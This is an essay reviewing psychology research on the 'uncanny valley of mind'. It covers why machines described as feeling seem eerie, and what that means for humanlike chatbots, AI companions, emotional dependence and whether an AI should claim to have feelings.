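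Gray and Wegner's own numbers suggest that perceived feelings may explain only part of the eeriness of Kaspar's face. Their supercomputer with feelings scored 3.5 points higher on perceived experience than the ordinary one and about 2 points higher on eeriness, or roughly 0.6 points of eeriness for each point of experience. Kaspar's face raised perceived experience by only 0.41 points, which at the same rate should add about 0.24 points of eeriness, but the face added 0.45. Perceived feelings would then account for around half of the effect. The calculation is crude because it applies a rate from a computer described in a text to a robot shown in a video.

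Ratajczyk regards configural processing as the best-supported explanation for why some humanlike faces disturb people. On this account, people take in a face as a whole and are disturbed by small errors in how its parts fit together. This can't explain why people felt uneasy when they read a paragraph about Ellix, which has no face.

MacDorman's conclusion therefore weakens the explanation of Mori's valley, but not the finding that descriptions of minds unsettle people. It applies mainly to one of Gray and Wegner's three experiments, the one with Kaspar, where the face changed and viewers inferred the feelings themselves. In the other two experiments, readers of the supercomputer texts saw no face, and everyone who read about the man saw the same picture of him.

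## What do the findings mean for AI that is made to seem human?

The answer depends on what "seem human" means, because people use "anthropomorphism" for at least three things: giving a machine human looks or speech, describing it as able to feel, and believing that it has a mind. Designers control looks and speech, while companies and journalists write the descriptions. Users form the belief themselves, sometimes despite advice against it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the humanlike behaviour of AI systems from people's perception of them.

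Most experiments on the uncanny valley of mind changed only the description of the machine or character. These include the experiments with Gray and Wegner's supercomputer, the characters in the virtual plaza, the robots described as tools, agents or experiencers, and Ellix. Gray and Wegner also changed appearance, by showing Kaspar from the front or from behind. Researchers can't change a belief directly, so they change what people see or read and then ask them what they believe.

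People's answers when asked whether an AI has a mind can be misleading. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) describes a survey in which Banks presented each of 469 people with one of four characters called Ray, three AIs and one human. People explained the behaviour of humanlike AIs in mental terms, but this tendency did not correlate with whether they said that Ray had a mind. Someone who insists that a chatbot is only a program may still treat it as if it wanted things.

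A machine's appearance can also matter more than how it is described. In a 2020 experiment that Guingrich and Graziano recount, Stein and colleagues introduced 134 German speakers to either Cleverbot, a text chatbot, or a humanoid robot with a computer-generated woman's face. They told participants that the machine ran on either a simple algorithm or a complex one with empathy and emotions. Participants saw more mind in the robot, whichever explanation they had been given. If a company puts a human face on its product, a note that it is only software may do little to change how much mind people see in it.

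Descriptions affect what people believe about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chen (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented these models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the others that the models have mental capacities, and a follow-up with 604 people had the same result. Chen's examples of these capacities, having intentions and remembering things, are closer to agency than to experience, so it is less certain that the video also made people think a chatbot can suffer.

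### Smart speakers and chatbots

Gray and Wegner's findings about a supercomputer suggested that a machine without a body can unsettle people. In 2020 Taylor and colleagues tested this idea with a household device. They asked 115 adults to rate the uncanniness of a hypothetical future smart speaker described as having experience, agency, both or neither.

People found the speaker with experience alone significantly more uncanny than the speaker with agency alone or the one with neither. They also found the speaker with both more uncanny than the one with neither, but the difference between the speaker with both and the one with agency alone only approached statistical significance.

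The speaker with both agency and experience helps to interpret the Ellix experiments, which could not separate the effects of the two. For the speaker, feelings seem to have been what mattered, and there is no sign that adding agency made things worse. But the groups were small, with about 29 people in each if Taylor and colleagues divided them evenly. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around d = 0.75, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of agency. Planning may also matter less in a speaker than in a robot that can move around.

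Taylor and colleagues' speaker existed only in a written description, whereas a chatbot produces warm or sympathetic sentences itself and users judge what is behind them. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied how warm, competent and empathetic language models were. Models seemed more human when they were warmer or showed more affective empathy (sharing a feeling) or cognitive empathy (understanding it). Competence had no detectable effect on how human they seemed.

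Medium warmth produced most of the increase in perceived human-likeness. It raised ratings by about 1.0 points over minimal warmth, while maximal warmth raised them by 1.3, and the difference between medium and maximal was not significant. The published effect sizes, d = 0.31 and d = 0.40, can't be compared with the much larger ones for Ellix, because each of these two equals the test statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom (6.98 ÷ √497 ≈ 0.31).

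The pattern resembles Gray and Wegner's if warmth roughly corresponds to experience and competence to agency. But seeming human doesn't necessarily make a machine eerie, and users may not have minded that emotional language made the models more humanlike.

In her newest work, Mara, with Bauer, Tschopp, Grosswieser and Kraus, showed laypeople and AI experts vignettes based on realistic conversations with a language model. Human-IST's *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026) summarises the results. In both groups, people who knew more about AI anthropomorphised the model less. Laypeople who anthropomorphised it more had stronger intentions to use it, while among experts anthropomorphising was associated with discomfort.

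The result for laypeople is nearly the opposite of what the uncanny valley of mind would predict. It is only a correlation, though, and people who already like chatbots may more readily see something human in them. Finding a chatbot humanlike is also milder than reading that a robot feels pain. Even so, of Mara's studies, this one is the closest to products people use every day, and it gives companies little commercial reason to make their chatbots less humanlike.

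### What Mara recommends, and why

Mara's advice has stayed much the same while the machines have changed. In the VolkswagenStiftung interview, which is undated but seems to come from after her 2018 appointment in Linz, she denies that robots have a consciousness or a psyche and urges developers to let people and machines complement each other instead of seeing them as competitors. In 2019 she told Fronius, an Austrian technology company, that the media's focus on humanoid robots creates "false anxiety".

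Mara goes further in *How Siri and Alexa bring back outdated gender stereotypes*, an undated zeit.de interview. She asks whether voice assistants should sound human at all, and says she would prefer machines to be "portrayed and perceived as machines". The page that reprints the interview also includes her best-known statement of this position, that intelligent machines "should not copy humans, but complement and support them".

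Around the start of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Mara told Jungnikl-Gossy, in *Hat künstliche Intelligenz mehr Hirn als unser Hausverstand?*, that some programs act like a girlfriend while treating whatever the user says as data and mirroring it back. She would rather have AI as a tool, and social robots that put a lonely grandmother in touch with other people. Mara (2024), in her May talk *The Future is Cognitive*, called for less mystifying language about AI, because users without technical expertise often have false expectations of it.

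Only part of this is based on experiments. In the 2026 paper, people who knew more about AI anthropomorphised it less. This supports her call for better public understanding, but it does not show that teaching people about AI would change how they see it. Chen's videos are better evidence that information can change beliefs, although the clearest change was towards seeing more mind in the models.

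Mara's warning that robots become eerie if they are too humanlike is less certain than it sounds in interviews. Her meta-analysis was inconclusive for androids, and the story about Telenoid made the robot seem both more humanlike and less eerie. Keeping robots recognisable as machines may be a sensible precaution, but her experiments do not show that it is necessary.

The claim that robots have no psyche is about how machines work, and experiments on how people see them cannot support it. The view that machines should complement people instead of copying them is a value judgement. Mara defends it to Jungnikl-Gossy by appealing to three basic psychological needs (autonomy, competence and social relationships), all of which she thinks AI affects. Psychologists can test whether a chatbot leaves its users lonelier or less independent, but they cannot determine by experiment how much that should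 count against convenience or profit.

Some of her reasons are predictions about what machines will be unable to do, and these have held up less well. In the zeit.de interview, she thought it realistic that people would develop feelings for voice assistants, but doubted that love would work out because bots could not match human humour, creativity, spontaneity and sincere care. Doering (2026) writes about love relationships with AI companions, whose full range of functions costs about ten to thirty euros a month. Doering classes these relationships as parasocial because the system only simulates consciousness and feelings. Mara would presumably agree, but for some users the simulation is good enough. As machines improve, the case against humanlike AI gets weaker if it depends on their being poor imitators, but not if it is based on people's needs.

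### Should a machine claim to feel?

The eeriness experiments suggest that companies should avoid saying a product has feelings, because this will put people off. The evidence is good for written announcements but weaker for products that people can see or use. Viewers did not like Atlas any less when they heard that it could feel, and Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2016 study by Quadflieg and colleagues in which people felt less eeriness the more they perceived a typically human mind.

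The rule also covers only explicit claims, so a developer could drop the claim and keep the warm tone, which is what most defenders of humanlike design care about. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* credits humanlike behaviour with improving mental health support, helping people keep up good habits and making stories more enjoyable. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) accepts that the usual concerns are legitimate but argues that research on language models focuses too much on risks. A warm tone may still lead users to conclude that the chatbot feels something, even if the company never says so.

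A better reason to avoid the claim is that it may have no basis. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* discussed an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini about whether a particular book was in its training data. Gemini cannot look up its training data, so its answer is very weak evidence, unlike the answer of a human author, who would generally know whether they had read the book. A chatbot's statement "I feel sad" is open to similar doubt, even if users enjoy hearing it.

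Defenders of humanlike AI can reply that a useful purpose offsets the unease. In Appel and colleagues' nursing setting, the robot's mind made less difference to how eerie it seemed. Familiarity might reduce the unease more. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that long, comfortable and safe exposure could turn unease into liking, and that uncanny valley effects may disappear as humanlike AI spreads. If they are right, the argument that claiming feelings makes AI less accepted will only hold for a while. But an AI's claim to have feelings is no truer because the AI is useful or familiar. Uses such as care and companionship also involve people who are ill or lonely, and who may be easier to mislead.

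### People who feel no unease

Soon after Mara's four-year-old daughter began using the family's smart speaker, she asked, "Mummy, how is Alexa?" The child wasn't frightened, but Mara, a psychologist, became uneasy and banned the device from the flat.

Much of the current concern about chatbots is about users like this, who feel comfortable with them and become attached. Nicolaus (2026), in *KI-Chatbots*, reports an emotion researcher's warning that people who confide in chatbots can become emotionally dependent on them, and that young people are especially at risk. In Badische Zeitung's *KI nimmt auf Skepsis keine Rücksicht* (2026), the Freiburg psychologist Markus Heinrichs explains how people who regularly share their worries and longings with AI come to feel real closeness. Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, tell physicians to watch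 for harm to mental health from anthropomorphising chatbots. The title of a study of relationships with ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), does not suggest much unease.

Mara's 2026 results suggest that unease may not protect the people at risk of becoming attached to AI, because they may not feel it. Experts felt uneasy, while laypeople who saw the model as humanlike wanted to use it more. People who find chatbots creepy are also likely to stop using them, so the remaining regular users are mostly people who are comfortable with them. The eeriness experiments did not follow people through months of conversation, so they provide little evidence about this group.

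Attachment might affect other people as well. Guingrich and Graziano argue that when users see an AI as conscious, the way they treat it can carry over into how they treat humans, though they admit that findings on this are limited and sometimes indirect. In the zeit.de interview, Mara also suggests that the way people talk to assistants could influence how they deal with each other, unless they clearly perceive the assistants as machines.

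In their comment on the uncanny valley of mind, Stein and MacDorman write that researchers are now exploring the acceptable boundaries for simulating human intelligence, emotion, empathy and creativity. Stein and MacDorman do not propose a boundary themselves. They ask how deceptive relationships with technology will become, and how narcissistic people will become as "ever more compliant machines" replace the humans in their lives. They call for a clear account of what machines should and should not do, and worry that financial and political interests will override it.

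Users' unease is a poor basis for limiting humanlike AI, because people find compliant machines pleasant. A rule that allowed any simulation users were comfortable with would readily allow the most agreeable companions, including those that worry Stein and MacDorman most. A limit that addressed their concerns would have to depend on other things, such as whether users are deceived about what they are talking to, become dependent on it or lose touch with other people.

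### Unease and real minds

Eeriness is no evidence about whether a machine has a mind. To count as evidence, unease would have to be more likely, or less likely, when a mind is present than when it is absent. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of a mind, given the unease = odds beforehand × (probability of unease if there is a mind ÷ probability of unease if there is none)

In the experiments, people found Ellix eerier when they read a description of it as having a mind, although neither version described a real machine. Anyone can write the same description of a machine that feels and one that does not. If people react to the description alone, the two probabilities in the formula are equal, and the reaction does not change the odds that the machine has a mind.

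A lack of unease also doesn't show whether a machine has a mind. A conscious program would probably unsettle nobody if it had no face, made no emotional remarks and came with no claims about its inner life. A mindless robot with a woman's face might unsettle many people, since Stein and colleagues' participants attributed more mind to the face regardless of what they had been told about the algorithm.

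Stein and MacDorman separate the two questions in the same way. They consider present-day AI far from genuine human emotion, but think the impression of emotion alone may disturb people. Guingrich and Graziano leave open whether AI can be conscious and study the consequences of people believing that it is. Mara takes a position on the machines themselves, which has to be judged on evidence about how they are built and how they work internally.
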